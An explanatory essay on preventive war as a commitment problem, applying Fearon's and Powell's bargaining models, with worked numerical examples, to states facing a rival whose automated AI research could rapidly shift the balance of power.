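# Preventive War and the Commitment Problem When a State Nears Self-Accelerating AI

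## Why rational states fight, and what automated AI research adds

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to grow weaker relative to a rival. Writers on international politics since Thucydides have named the fear of a rising power as a cause of war. Since the 1990s, political scientists have mostly explained preventive war as a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some deal to fighting, but one of them will have reason to break the deal later and nobody can enforce it.

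The theory grew up around armies, territory and nuclear programmes. It has entered debates on artificial intelligence because AI companies now use their own systems to do a growing part of AI research. If that work starts to feed on itself, the state where it happens might pull far ahead of others in a short time. Another state that expects this has a motive to act first, whether by attack, by sabotage, by racing to catch up or by walking out of an agreement. Call the state whose power others expect to rise the leader, even if it is the weaker one today, and call the state that expects to lose ground the rival. (Theorists write of "rising" and "declining" states.)

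### Why war is a puzzle

Wars are costly, yet they recur. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a theory of war has to start from this fact. Whatever settlement a war ends in, the two governments could have agreed to it beforehand and avoided the loss of lives and money. An explanation of war between sensible leaders must therefore show what stopped them from reaching that settlement, not just that one side hoped to gain by fighting.

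In Fearon's illustration, two players can agree on how to split $100, or either can start a war. War costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20). Neither should accept less than that, and any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than fighting. Theorists call this set of splits the bargaining range. The bargaining surplus is the $40 that remains after each side gets the $30 it could expect from war. It equals the total cost of the war, so the bargaining range is wider when war would be more destructive.

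This result rests on two modest assumptions, that states do not seek risk for its own sake and that the stake can be divided finely enough. Some stakes, such as a throne, seem impossible to divide, and Fearon grants that this could in principle lead rational states to war. He thinks it seldom does, because governments can pay each other or link one issue to another. In the nineteenth century, for example, the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

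The puzzle also undercuts some familiar explanations. No world government exists to stop states from fighting, but that alone does not explain why they would choose an option that harms them both. One state's growing power does not explain it either. A rising state has good reason to avoid an attack while it is still weak, and it could offer concessions, now and later, to prevent one. An explanation of war must also show why such an offer would fail.

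### Private information and commitment problems

Fearon's first explanation is private information. Leaders know their own armies and resolve better than their opponents do, and they can get better terms by seeming strong, so opponents have reason to discount their claims. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, the Japanese government knew far better than the Tsar's ministers how its reformed army would perform in Northeast Asia. Telling the Russians that the army was strong would have achieved nothing, since a weak Japan would have made the same claim, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. The Russians believed they were in a strong position and refused to compromise, and the Japanese cabinet chose war.

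His other answer, the commitment problem, needs no secrets at all. Suppose both governments agree on the leader's chance of winning a war today, and agree too that the chance will be higher next year. Next year the leader will ask for a larger share, and the rival will give way, because by then fighting would serve it even worse. The rival can work this out now. It compares a war fought at today's odds with a peace whose terms will worsen as soon as the balance shifts. The leader would like to tip the comparison with a generous offer, but all it can actually hand over is what is on the table today. Its promise to stay generous next year has no force, because next year it will have both the power and a reason to ask for more. If the expected decline is large enough compared with the cost of war, even conceding everything at once falls short, and the rival does better to attack. (Robert Powell,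 another political scientist, later gave this condition the form of a short inequality.)

The rival in this argument attacks because, in Fearon's phrase, it "fears the peace it will have to accept". It need not expect an invasion or think the leader greedy or deceitful. Each government fully understands the other's motives and knows that the other would like to avoid the losses of war. The rival also has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, the leader would gain nothing by asking for them, and the rival would have no reason to attack now.

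Fearon's main historical case is 1914. German leaders feared that as Russia's military power grew, its actions in the Balkans could threaten the survival of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have wished to promise not to go that far. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a more aggressive Russian policy, and Russia would have gradually adopted one. Fearon thinks such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He claims only that this fear may have made Berlin much more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

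Preventive and preemptive attacks are different, although writers often use the words interchangeably. A state attacks preemptively when it believes that the other side is about to strike and that it is better off striking first. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers without an effective sheriff. Both would rather live in peace than duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and neither can trust the other not to. Israel's attack on Egyptian forces in 1967 is the textbook example. A state attacks preventively when it faces no imminent threat but expects one to develop. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building a nuclear weapon it did not yet have. In *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, the political scientist Matthew Kocher also classes the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as preventive. Saddam Hussein turned out to have no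 nuclear programme, which shows that a preventive attack can rest on little more than an expectation.

The remedies also differ. A hotline between capitals can calm a government that fears an attack tonight, but not one that expects to be much weaker in five years.

### What automated AI research could change

Automating AI research means having AI systems do the work of building AI systems, including writing the code, running the experiments and choosing what to try next. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe how this could compound. Better AI systems would act as a larger and faster research workforce, which would build still better systems and so enlarge the workforce again. The group includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two companies trying to automate this work. The group reports that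 AI systems already write most of the code inside such companies.

Self-acceleration begins when AI systems do enough of the research that each generation speeds up the development of the next. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses a broader term, recursive self-improvement, for any use of AI to improve AI, including cases where the gains soon fade. Those cases would matter much less to a rival than self-acceleration would.

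One reason to expect a shift of power between states is that, as Ord points out, accelerating AI research would widen the gap between the most capable system and a competitor a few months behind. Suppose the rival trails by six months. At a steady pace, it will have today's best systems in half a year. But if the leader's research begins to run at ten times the old speed, then six months later the leader has made five years' worth of progress at the old pace while the rival has made six months' worth, and the gap has grown from six months to five years. The rival's research may eventually accelerate in the same way, but it will start from far behind.

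The factor of ten is only an illustration, and Chan and colleagues list four things that could keep the real figure down: good ideas get harder to find, experiments need scarce computing power and data, some tasks may resist automation, and some steps take time, such as training runs that can last three months or more. They call the evidence preliminary and mixed, but on balance they read it as consistent with an explosion.

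A lead in AI would also have to become a lead in power. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest this could happen through new weapons, devastating cyberattacks or finely designed influence operations. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes a slower route, in which faster science and higher industrial productivity change the distribution of power through economic growth. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, state that AI will reshape the balance of power among nations.

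The most extreme of these possibilities is what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough power for one state to get its way against all others and keep that position. It is disputed whether AI could give a state this advantage. The state would have to limit the harm from any retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could bear, and Patell and Guest consider the technical conditions for this demanding. In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon himself argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers.

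That is a serious objection to the most dramatic scenarios, but less of one to the commitment problem, which depends on what the rival expects. Patell and Guest warn that an adversary that feared for its survival might be tempted into preventive action even if a decisive advantage later proved impossible. The problem can also arise well short of a decisive advantage, if the rival expects its odds to fall far enough. Chan and colleagues raise the same danger when they write that rivals might "take or threaten preemptive action" against a state about to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. In Fearon's terms that action would be preventive, since nobody in their scenario is about to attack.

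Disbelief in superintelligent AI can also keep a rival from attacking. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine a war against a nuclear-armed state over seemingly harmless research, and think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction for now. But they think a government facing the prospect of an opponent's decisive advantage might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the opponent's leading AI systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion.

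Companies build most of these systems, but Patell and Guest argue that their progress can still be seen as a shift in power between states. They note that governments can buy the capabilities or draw closer to the companies, and that rivals may assume close ties where few exist. Chinese military researchers, for instance, read the success of Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as a sign of American state power.

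### The trap, and the idea of a trigger

The leader would willingly promise restraint, since it would much rather rise peacefully than fight before its new strength arrives. The rival would accept the promise if it could rely on it. But the leader would have to keep its promise at a time when it no longer needs the rival's consent. Different people may govern by then, or the same people may want more once dominance is within reach, and no court or police force above the two states can enforce the promise. As Kocher puts it, both know that the guarantee would be worthless once the leader is dominant, so the rival has no reason to believe it now, however sincerely the leader means it.

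A numerical example illustrates the size of the trap. The values are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and nobody has measured the real ones. The leader would win a war today with probability p = 0.4. Next year that probability rises by Δ = 0.5, to 0.9, and stays there. War destroys a share d = 0.2 of what is at stake, whoever wins. Both sides value the future slightly less than the present, so a benefit next year is worth δ = 0.95 times the same benefit this year. The stake is worth 100 units in each year of peace.

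| | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's yearly value from war | Rival's yearly value from war | Leader's share in a split both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 0.4 | 32 | 48 | 32 to 52 |
| From next year | 0.9 | 72 | 8 | 72 to 92 |

War leaves 80 of the 100 units for the winner, so at today's odds the leader can expect 0.4 × 80 = 32 from fighting and the rival 0.6 × 80 = 48. The other 20 units are the bargaining surplus, which exists in both years, so in each year there is a peaceful split that both sides prefer to war. But no single split works in both years. The rival will concede at most 52 today, and from next year the leader will accept no less than 72, so the leader will want to reopen any division that both accept now. The rival can insist on at least 48 this year, but after that it can expect at most 28 and perhaps only 8.

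Even if the leader let the rival take all 100 units this year, that would do little to make up for the long run of poor years that follow. With δ at 0.95, the present year carries only 5% of the weight of all years from now on.

Fearon notes that, without depending on trust, the leading state can remove the reason to attack it by limiting the source of its new strength or transferring some of it. European powers that gained territory sometimes did this by allowing their neighbours compensating gains. For AI, the source would be automated research. Few governments would give that up today, while nobody knows when or whether self-acceleration will come.

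This makes it attractive to settle the limits now and bring them into force later. Chan and colleagues urge governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, and Ord counts "enforced pauses when various capability levels are reached" among the possible restrictions. In a triggered agreement, states agree on duties in advance, but the main ones begin only when AI research automation reaches a measured milestone, called the trigger. Two states might agree, for example, that once inspectors find AI systems completing half of the research projects at any leading laboratory without human help, both states will stop training more capable systems until they have negotiated limits.

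Signatories give up little when they sign an agreement of this kind, and a rival that trusts it has a reason to wait. But its duties take effect just when the leader has most to gain by ignoring them. The measurement that sets off the trigger would also give the rival its clearest evidence that the jump in power is close, and Rendall and colleagues think a nuclear-armed state might accept the risk of war in that situation. A trigger could therefore ease the commitment problem or make it worse.

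## When a shift in power leaves no peaceful bargain

Whether the leader can make any offer that keeps the rival from attacking depends on how much the leader's chance of winning is about to rise, how much a war would destroy, and how much both sides care about later years. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) combines these factors in one inequality. It assumes that both governments know all the figures, so bluffing and misjudgement play no part. Powell grants that states do misjudge one another, but he thought that explanations based on ignorance had trouble accounting for some important wars. In the 1930s, for example, the British government made concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and went to war once it had become fairly sure.

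### The most the leader can offer

Suppose a stake yields the same benefit every year, and one full year's benefit counts as 1 (the 100 units of the earlier table). If each year is worth 0.95 as much as the year before, all years from now on are worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. In Powell's model, war is a single lottery. From then on, the winner keeps the stake, less the share that the fighting destroyed, and the loser gets nothing.

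On this scale, fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 20 = 9.6 to the rival and 0.4 × 0.8 × 20 = 6.4 to the leader. In a year, when the leader's chance of winning is 0.9, war will be worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 20 = 14.4 to the leader.

Suppose the leader wants to buy peace. This year it can give up the entire benefit, worth 1. From next year it can take 14.4 of the 20 by force, so the remaining 5.6 is all that it can credibly leave to the rival. Seen from today, that is worth 0.95 × 5.6 = 5.32. The best peaceful deal therefore gives the rival 6.32, the rival can get 9.6 by fighting, and so it fights. The leader is 3.28 short, and it has nothing left to offer that the rival could rely on. (These figures, and all later ones for the running example, are arithmetic from the model with assumed values.)

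The same steps work in symbols. Write L₀ and R₀ for what the leader and the rival can secure by fighting this year, L₁ for what the leader can secure by fighting next year, and V for the value of all years together. War follows when

R₀ > 1 + δ(V − L₁).

One year's benefit plus the discounted value of everything after it is simply the value of everything, so 1 + δV = V. Using this, and subtracting L₀ from both sides, gives Powell's general condition:

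δL₁ − L₀ > V − (L₀ + R₀).

The left side is the yearly growth in the leader's power, measured by what it can take by force. The right side is the bargaining surplus. War follows when the growth exceeds the surplus, as it does here, 7.28 to 4. The inequality applies to more than armies. Powell also uses it for coups, civil wars, and political parties that write rigid rules into a bureaucracy before their opponents take office.

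For war between two states, the amounts that each can secure depend on p, Δ, d and δ. The leader can secure p(1 − d)/(1 − δ) this year and (p + Δ)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) next year, and the rival can secure (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) this year. Putting these in and multiplying through by 1 − δ leaves

[δ(p + Δ) − p](1 − d) > d.

In the running example the left side is 0.455 × 0.8 = 0.364, well above 0.2. As δ approaches 1, meaning that the future counts almost fully, the leader's starting chance p drops out and the condition shrinks to

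Δ(1 − d) > d.

Writers on preventive war usually have this short form in mind. The left side is what the rival gives up each year by fighting after the shift instead of before it, and the right side is what war destroys each year. With Δ at 0.5 and d at 0.2, the inequality is 0.4 > 0.2.

A smaller rise in the leader's power need not lead to war. If war destroys 20% of the benefit and the other values stay the same, the leader's chance of winning can climb from 0.4 to about 0.68 before no acceptable deal remains. Patience makes war more likely here, although in many other settings it helps states cooperate. A rival will take the whole of this year's benefit and accept its later decline only if it gives next year less than about 0.72 of the weight of this year.

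### How destructive a war must be to keep the peace

By the same inequality, even a very large shift in power leaves room for a peaceful deal if war is destructive enough.

| Share of the stake that war destroys | Rival's value from fighting now | Rival's best peaceful deal | Rival's deal if the leader later keeps the whole surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.80 | 4.61 | 2.71 |
| 20% | 9.60 | 6.32 | 2.52 |
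| 30% | 8.40 | 8.03 | 2.33 |
| 40% | 7.20 | 9.74 | 2.14 |
| 50% | 6.00 | 11.45 | 1.95 |

The second and third columns cross at about 31%. Below that figure, no credible offer can stop the rival from attacking when the leader's chance is about to rise from 0.4 to 0.9. Above it, some deals are better for both sides than war. A more destructive war makes a peaceful bargain easier to reach because attacking today is less attractive to the rival and the leader would lose more by fighting to enforce its demands tomorrow.

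Starting from an even balance changes little. If the leader is about to go from a one-in-two chance of winning to certain victory, the short form gives 0.5(1 − d) > d, so war follows only if it destroys less than a third of the stake (31% with δ at 0.95). Even the largest possible shift, from no chance of winning to certainty, rules out every deal only if war destroys less than half of the stake. Under these assumptions, if both states expect war to destroy most of the stake, there is always some bargain they both prefer to fighting.

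That is less reassuring than it sounds. In the model, d is a permanent loss, a share missing from every later year, but countries often recover. A war that halved the yearly benefit for ten years, followed by full recovery, would destroy only 20% of the total at these discount rates. The figure is also an average over possible outcomes. An attack that would destroy 5% of the stake, but has a one-in-five chance of escalating into a war that destroys 80%, also has an expected loss of 20%. A rival that thinks it can probably keep a strike limited may therefore expect losses well below the threshold, even when the worst case is catastrophic.

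The limit also depends on who sets the terms after the shift. In Powell's version of the preventive war model, the rival makes the offers and the leader accepts whatever matches its value from fighting, so the rival collects the whole surplus in every later year. In Fearon's model, the leader announces a division each year and the rival either accepts it or fights. The leader then has no reason to leave the rival more than the 0.08 a year that the rival could expect from a hopeless war. As the last column of the table shows, peace is worth only 2.52 to the rival when war destroys 20% of the stake, and the rival attacks unless war would destroy about 90%.

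So no deal exists below the 31% line. Between 31% and 90%, peace holds only if the leader later leaves the rival more than it has to, which is another promise nobody can enforce. In an appendix, Powell makes the general point that a state with more bargaining power keeps more of the surplus and so is better protected against a loss of strength.

### One mechanism behind several kinds of war

Fearon described three separate commitment problems: preventive war, the temptation to strike first, and disputes over territory that is itself a source of strength. Powell's main claim is that all three arise from a shift in power larger than the bargaining surplus.

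An advantage from striking first can have the same effect as a shift in power. Suppose a state's chance of winning is higher by a margin m if it starts the war than if its opponent does. A state that holds back gives its opponent the chance to move first, which amounts to handing over power even though neither army has changed. For patient states, every peaceful division becomes unstable when m(1 − d) > d, which is the earlier condition with m in place of Δ. If war destroys 20% of what is at stake (d = 0.2), the margin has to exceed 25 percentage points. Two states that would each win 63% of the wars they started and 37% of the wars they did not would be just above that threshold.

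Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes a war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but he finds no sign that they thought one side was bound to attack whatever the outcome of the diplomatic dispute. They had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks a first-strike advantage more plausibly narrows the range of workable deals and makes other problems harder to solve. He thinks preventive motives are more common, and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgment that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive one.

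Territory can be a source of power when it gives its holder a military advantage, as the Golan Heights did in 1967. Giving up such territory strengthens the other side, which can then demand more. In a 1996 model that Powell re-examines, Fearon found that a state that foresees these demands will still concede rather than fight, so long as small concessions bring small changes in strength. The stronger side takes a little at a time and always stops just short of the point where the other would rather fight. War becomes possible when one more concession would bring a sudden gain in strength, as control of a mountain pass or a river crossing might.

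The size of the sudden gain needed to rule out a peaceful bargain depends on who makes the offers. If the state that gives ground makes them, Powell finds that the other side's chance of winning has to rise by more than d/(1 − d), or 25 percentage points when war destroys 20% (d = 0.2). If the state that gains ground makes them, a jump of any size can be enough for patient states. An AI research milestone would resemble the mountain pass if little changed before it and a great deal changed just after. States could then bargain through years of gradual progress and still find no acceptable terms at the final step to the milestone.

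Powell also rejects Fearon's concession that a stake which cannot be split might leave no deal that both sides prefer to war, because the two states could draw lots with the same odds that war would give them. In the running example, the leader would take everything with probability 0.4 and the rival with probability 0.6. Since the draw destroys nothing, it is worth 8 to the leader and 12 to the rival, compared with 6.4 and 9.6 from war. The obstacle is that the loser could refuse to accept the result. A decisive strategic advantage cannot be split, since by definition only one state can hold it. If Powell is right, the main difficulty would be getting the losing state to abide by an agreement about who gets it.

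Powell treats the cost of deterrence as a separate cause of war, one that doesn't require an expected shift in power. Holding off an opponent costs money every year, and a state may prefer one war to paying indefinitely. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying far enough ahead of the Soviet Union to deter it might, if it went on indefinitely, drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In Powell's model, if two very patient states together spent more than 20% of their resources on deterring each other, and war would destroy 20%, at least one of them would rather fight.

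### Slow shifts that add up

Powell's inequality compares this year with next year, so writers who use it speak of "large, rapid" shifts in power. Colin Krainin showed in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* that slow but persistent shifts can also cause war.

Suppose the leader's power grows in small steps over n years. However generous it is along the way, it will end up able to take Lₙ by force, and it cannot credibly promise to accept less. The rival can therefore get at most the whole value V minus δⁿLₙ from peace. If it can secure more by fighting today, peace cannot last until the end of the rise, even if each step looks tolerable.

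For states that value the future almost as much as the present, only the total shift in power matters. If the leader's chance of winning rises by 0.1 a year for five years, the rival loses 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 from each step. That is well short of the 0.2 that war destroys, so a rival that looked only one year ahead would always wait. But the five steps together produce a loss of 0.4, the same as the single jump. Discounting weakens the effect, because a loss spread over many years weighs less today.

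Krainin's result suggests that a rival government could conclude it would be better off fighting early than at any later point, even if it saw the leader's AI laboratories improve only a little each quarter. It would need to be confident that the trend would continue.

### Bargaining over power itself

All these calculations take the shift in power as given. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, objects that states rarely do, because they negotiate over weapons, bases, borders and troop positions, all of which affect who would win a war. Fearon had mentioned that a leader could limit or share the source of its new strength, and Chadefaux works out when this is enough to prevent war.

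He puts this into a two-period model in which each offer divides both the territory and the resources that decide wars. War never happens in this model, however large or sudden the shift in power would otherwise have been. In the running example, the leader would have to give up enough of its coming strength to hold its chance of winning a war next year at about 0.68 instead of 0.9. The rival's best peaceful deal would then be worth 9.6, the same as it would get from fighting now. The leader would get 10.4, compared with 6.4 from war.

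Chadefaux gives historical examples. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept France's rebuilt navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. In 1772 Russia, whose victories over Turkey had alarmed Austria, joined in a partition of Poland that gave Austria territory as compensation. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded by treaty in 1951, is perhaps the most instructive case for AI. It put French and German coal and steel production under a common authority that could watch for cheating and impose fines. Germany could keep growing, but its neighbours would have had early warning if it turned that growth into weapons. Chadefaux suspects that many more such bargains leave no record, because governments often hold back quietly before anyone complains.

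These cases show that states sometimes bargain over power, but not how often such bargains prevent wars. Chadefaux also identifies conditions under which the remedy fails, and several of them closely fit AI research.

Some sources of power are hard to transfer, and he mentions knowledge, experience and morale. He thinks this matters less than it might seem, because knowledge wins wars only in combination with material things that states can limit. For AI, the obvious material component is computing hardware. Whether limiting hardware would restrain the leader's power enough is a technical question, and his model assumes that it would. Some capabilities are also indivisible. His example is a first nuclear weapon, which a state either has or doesn't. A state may therefore be unable to satisfy its rival without giving up so much that it comes to fear the rival instead.

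A second difficulty comes from sources of power that are also valuable in themselves. Chadefaux's peaceful result assumes that "cannons do not increase utility", so a state that gives them up loses only its military edge. He doubts that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. When the same asset provides both wealth and strength, peace can fail if the states value the future differently. The danger arises when the declining state is patient and the rising one is impatient, because the rising state will not make a large sacrifice now for later gains. AI research is such an asset, since a leading state that held it back would lose medicines and industrial productivity along with military power.

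Third states make a peaceful bargain even harder to reach. Chadefaux sketches a case in which one state stands between two others. If it weakens itself to calm the first, it loses ground to the second, so it can come to prefer war with the first. The more neighbours it has, the more it gives up with each concession. A leader in AI that slowed its laboratories to reassure one rival would likewise lose ground to every other state close behind it.

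Concessions can also put leaders in danger at home. In 1930 an assailant tried to kill the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, who had enraged the army and right-wing politicians by signing the London naval agreement. A government that gives up some of its strength also cannot bind its successor, which may want to rebuild.

### How fighting could end the problem

If the problem is that the leader cannot keep a promise, it is not obvious how war would solve it, as Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace*. In Powell's lottery, war trivially ends the problem by eliminating one side. But Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 that ended short of total military victory, when both sides could have kept fighting but chose to stop. If the commitment problem remained when they stopped, it is hard to see how it could have caused the war. If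 it was gone, the theory has to explain how fighting removed it.

They answer with a model in which war is a series of battles that wear down both sides. A state that attacks while its opponent is standing down is much more likely to win that battle, so peace holds only if each side can deter a surprise attack by threatening enough further fighting. But both know that they would take the first good chance to settle, so neither believes that the other would fight for long. While both are rich and the prize is large, a surprise attack is worth the risk, and they keep fighting. The battles use up resources and reduce what a surprise attack could win, until the threat of even a short further war is enough to deter one and peace becomes possible.

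One of their numerical examples shows how much both sides can lose this way. Each side starts with 30 units, and they fight over a prize of 12. Each side loses 1 unit per battle, and every battle carries an 18% chance that one of them collapses. They fight twelve battles before peace becomes possible. The total has then shrunk from 72 units to 48, so an even split gives each side 24. A side that gave up the whole prize without a fight would have kept its 30.

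The example is less helpful for explaining negotiated peace than it first appears. The chance that neither side collapses in twelve battles is 0.82^12, or about 9%. With these numbers, about nine wars in ten would still end in the ruin of one side, which is far from the pattern of real wars that the paper sets out to explain. The numbers are meant only to illustrate the mechanism, and other values would give other proportions.

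They also conclude that a large, rapid shift is not enough to cause war, because its size depends partly on what the two sides do. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides did not act to make the shift smaller. The shift they study comes from surprise in battle, but they argue that the lesson applies to other sources of sudden change. This suggests that a war over AI research would ease the rival's fear only if it reduced the leader's expected jump, for example by destroying computing centres or scattering the people who knew how to use them. A war that left the research intact would leave the rival poorer and in much the same position as before.

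### What the model leaves out

In Powell's model, the rival cares only about average outcomes. It values a 60% chance of everything the same as a certain 60%, and treats defeat as no worse than getting nothing. A government that valued its country's survival above all else could be either less or more willing to attack. An attack today gives the rival a 40% chance of being wiped out. If it counts being wiped out as a further loss of more than 8.2, on the scale where the whole stake is worth 20, it does better to accept 6.32 in peace. But if it believes that the leader, once dominant, would very probably destroy it anyway, the same concern for survival gives it more reason to attack now. Fearon makes the related point that weapons that raise the chances of both total victory and total defeat may make war less attractive to states that care mostly about survival, even if the weapons favour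 the attacker.

The model also has only two players. Besides making concessions less attractive, third states can profit from a war that exhausts both sides, join the war, or shelter the loser.

Governments also do not decide as single minds. In one version of Powell's model, two factions share power, and the one in office expects a victory to strengthen its hold. Suppose the rival's ruling faction has a 50% chance of staying in power if there is peace and a 90% chance after a victory, and the faction out of power always gets a tenth of whatever the state has. With today's odds and costs from the running example, the ruling faction would need about 79% of the stake to prefer peace, but the leading state will give up at most 68%. War follows even if no shift in power between the two states is expected, although the rival as a whole would have accepted 48%. The rival's two factions cannot make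 a deal that would prevent the war, because the opposition cannot promise to look after the ruling faction once it has lost office.

The most important gap for AI is the kind of attack. In Powell's model, a war settles everything at once, so the rival can lock in 9.6 for ever. Bombing a computing centre or sabotaging a training run would eliminate neither state. At best it would postpone the leader's rise, and the leader could rebuild, retaliate and hide its next facility better. Such an attack is less destructive than a war but also secures much less, so neither the 9.6 nor the 31% line applies directly.

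## How far automated AI research could shift power, and how fast

The running example assumes that the leader's chance of winning a war jumps from 0.4 to 0.9 in a single year. For automated research to have that effect, faster research would have to produce better models, better models would have to produce new weapons or economic growth, and those would have to change who would win a war. Each step takes time and can lose part of the gain from the step before.

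### How slow a rise must be

A slow rise gives the leader more years to compensate the rival. Suppose the leader's chance climbs from 0.4 to 0.9 in equal yearly steps. Until the climb ends, the leader can let the rival keep all of each year's benefit. After that, the rival can count on only 5.6, as in the one-year case.

| Years the rise takes | Rival's best peaceful deal | Rival's value from fighting now | Result |
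|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 9.60 | War |
| 3 | 7.65 | 9.60 | War |
| 5 | 8.86 | 9.60 | War |
| 6 | 9.41 | 9.60 | War |
| 7 | 9.94 | 9.60 | Peace possible |
| 10 | 11.38 | 9.60 | Peace possible |

If the leader's rise takes seven years, the rival gets the full benefit for those years, worth 6.03 today, and a smaller benefit afterward, worth 3.91. The total of 9.94 is just more than it would get by fighting. If the rise takes six years, the rival gets one fewer year of the full benefit, and the total falls below what fighting would bring. The leader has no reason to break off early either, since at every point during the rise it gains more by waiting for its full strength than by fighting at once. If the leader kept part of the benefit during those years, the rise would have to be slower still for the rival to prefer peace.

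The more patient the states are, the longer the rise must take for peace to be possible. Peace becomes possible once they value the year in which the rise ends at less than about 72% of the current year. That requires a rise of at least four years at a discount factor (δ) of 0.90, seven at 0.95 and seventeen at 0.98. Larger shifts must also take longer. A rise to a 0.7 chance of winning causes war only if it takes a single year, a rise to 0.8 only if it takes four years or fewer, and a rise to certain victory only if it takes eight or fewer.

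The rival's incentive to attack depends on how quickly the odds shift, and a long wait before the shift only delays that incentive. If the odds held steady for ten years and then jumped within one, the rival would have no reason to attack today, but in the tenth year it would face the same choice as in the original example.

### From faster research to better models

AI already speeds up AI research to some degree. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that it delegates a growing share of AI development to its own systems and works faster as a result. It adds that no system can yet design and build its own successor unaided, and that this may never happen. It remains unclear whether faster research will produce AI that speeds up research further.

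In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a loop in which research makes algorithms more efficient, so that a model of a given ability takes less computing power to train. More efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models do more of the research. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up with a fixed number of researchers and chips. This is a stricter test than automation, because a laboratory could hand all of its research to AI and still slow down if good ideas became harder to find faster than AI became better at finding them.

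By the group's rough estimates, algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year, and so has the research effort behind it, counting both staff and computing power. If that pattern holds, tripling efficiency again takes three times the effort. The group estimates that a threefold gain in efficiency is worth about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. The loop sustains itself if those 7 points make AI useful enough to triple research effort, which requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15%. Based on AI engineers' reports about their own work, the group estimates the actual gain at about 9% per point since the arrival of coding agents (programs that write and run code on their own). At that rate, 7 points would not quite double research effort, and the rest of the tripling would have to come from more people and chips.

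A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. By arithmetic from the group's model, if loop strength stayed fixed, a 9% loop would in time make algorithms improve at about 2.4 times the rate that growth in staff and chips alone could support, and a loop at nine-tenths of the threshold would make them improve at ten times that rate. So a leader could open a wide gap without reaching self-sustaining acceleration, provided that its loop was stronger than the rival's.

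The gap between 9% and 15% is also smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. The group lists estimates of yearly efficiency gains from 2.5 times for the largest training runs to ten times for the whole development process. With its other values unchanged, the threshold rises to 18% at 2.5 times and falls to 7% at ten times, in which case the 9% loop would already be self-sustaining. The group thinks the 9% has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

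Direct evidence suggests that AI is becoming more useful in research, but it is hard to interpret. In one survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers estimated their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported a gain of about 4 times when describing its model Claude Mythos Preview. Favaro and Clark found that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures measure perceived productivity or code output, and a laboratory can write eight times as much code without a matching increase in discoveries. On tests of AI research, the newest systems generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to improve a piece of software, but they fail most of the complex debugging problems.

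Uneven ability of this kind could produce a brief speedup instead of lasting acceleration. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a hundred times as efficient cuts the total by just under half, and further gains there save almost nothing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models such losses as a general feature of the self-improvement loop, with only part of each gain surviving the process of generating, testing, training and deploying a successor. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because each extra agent brings more repetition and waste.

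Ord thinks the speed of any intelligence explosion depends heavily on the generation time, which is how long one round of self-improvement takes. AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but a better method for a main training run takes months to produce a better model, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines would take decades. He illustrates the extreme case with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI researchers ran on chips that they kept improving, and the first doubling of chip speed took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and speed would become infinite after four years. That requires generation times to shrink towards zero, which Ord considers very unlikely. He finds it more plausible that progress speeds up as AI takes over human steps, settles at a much faster but steady rate, and finally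 levels off.

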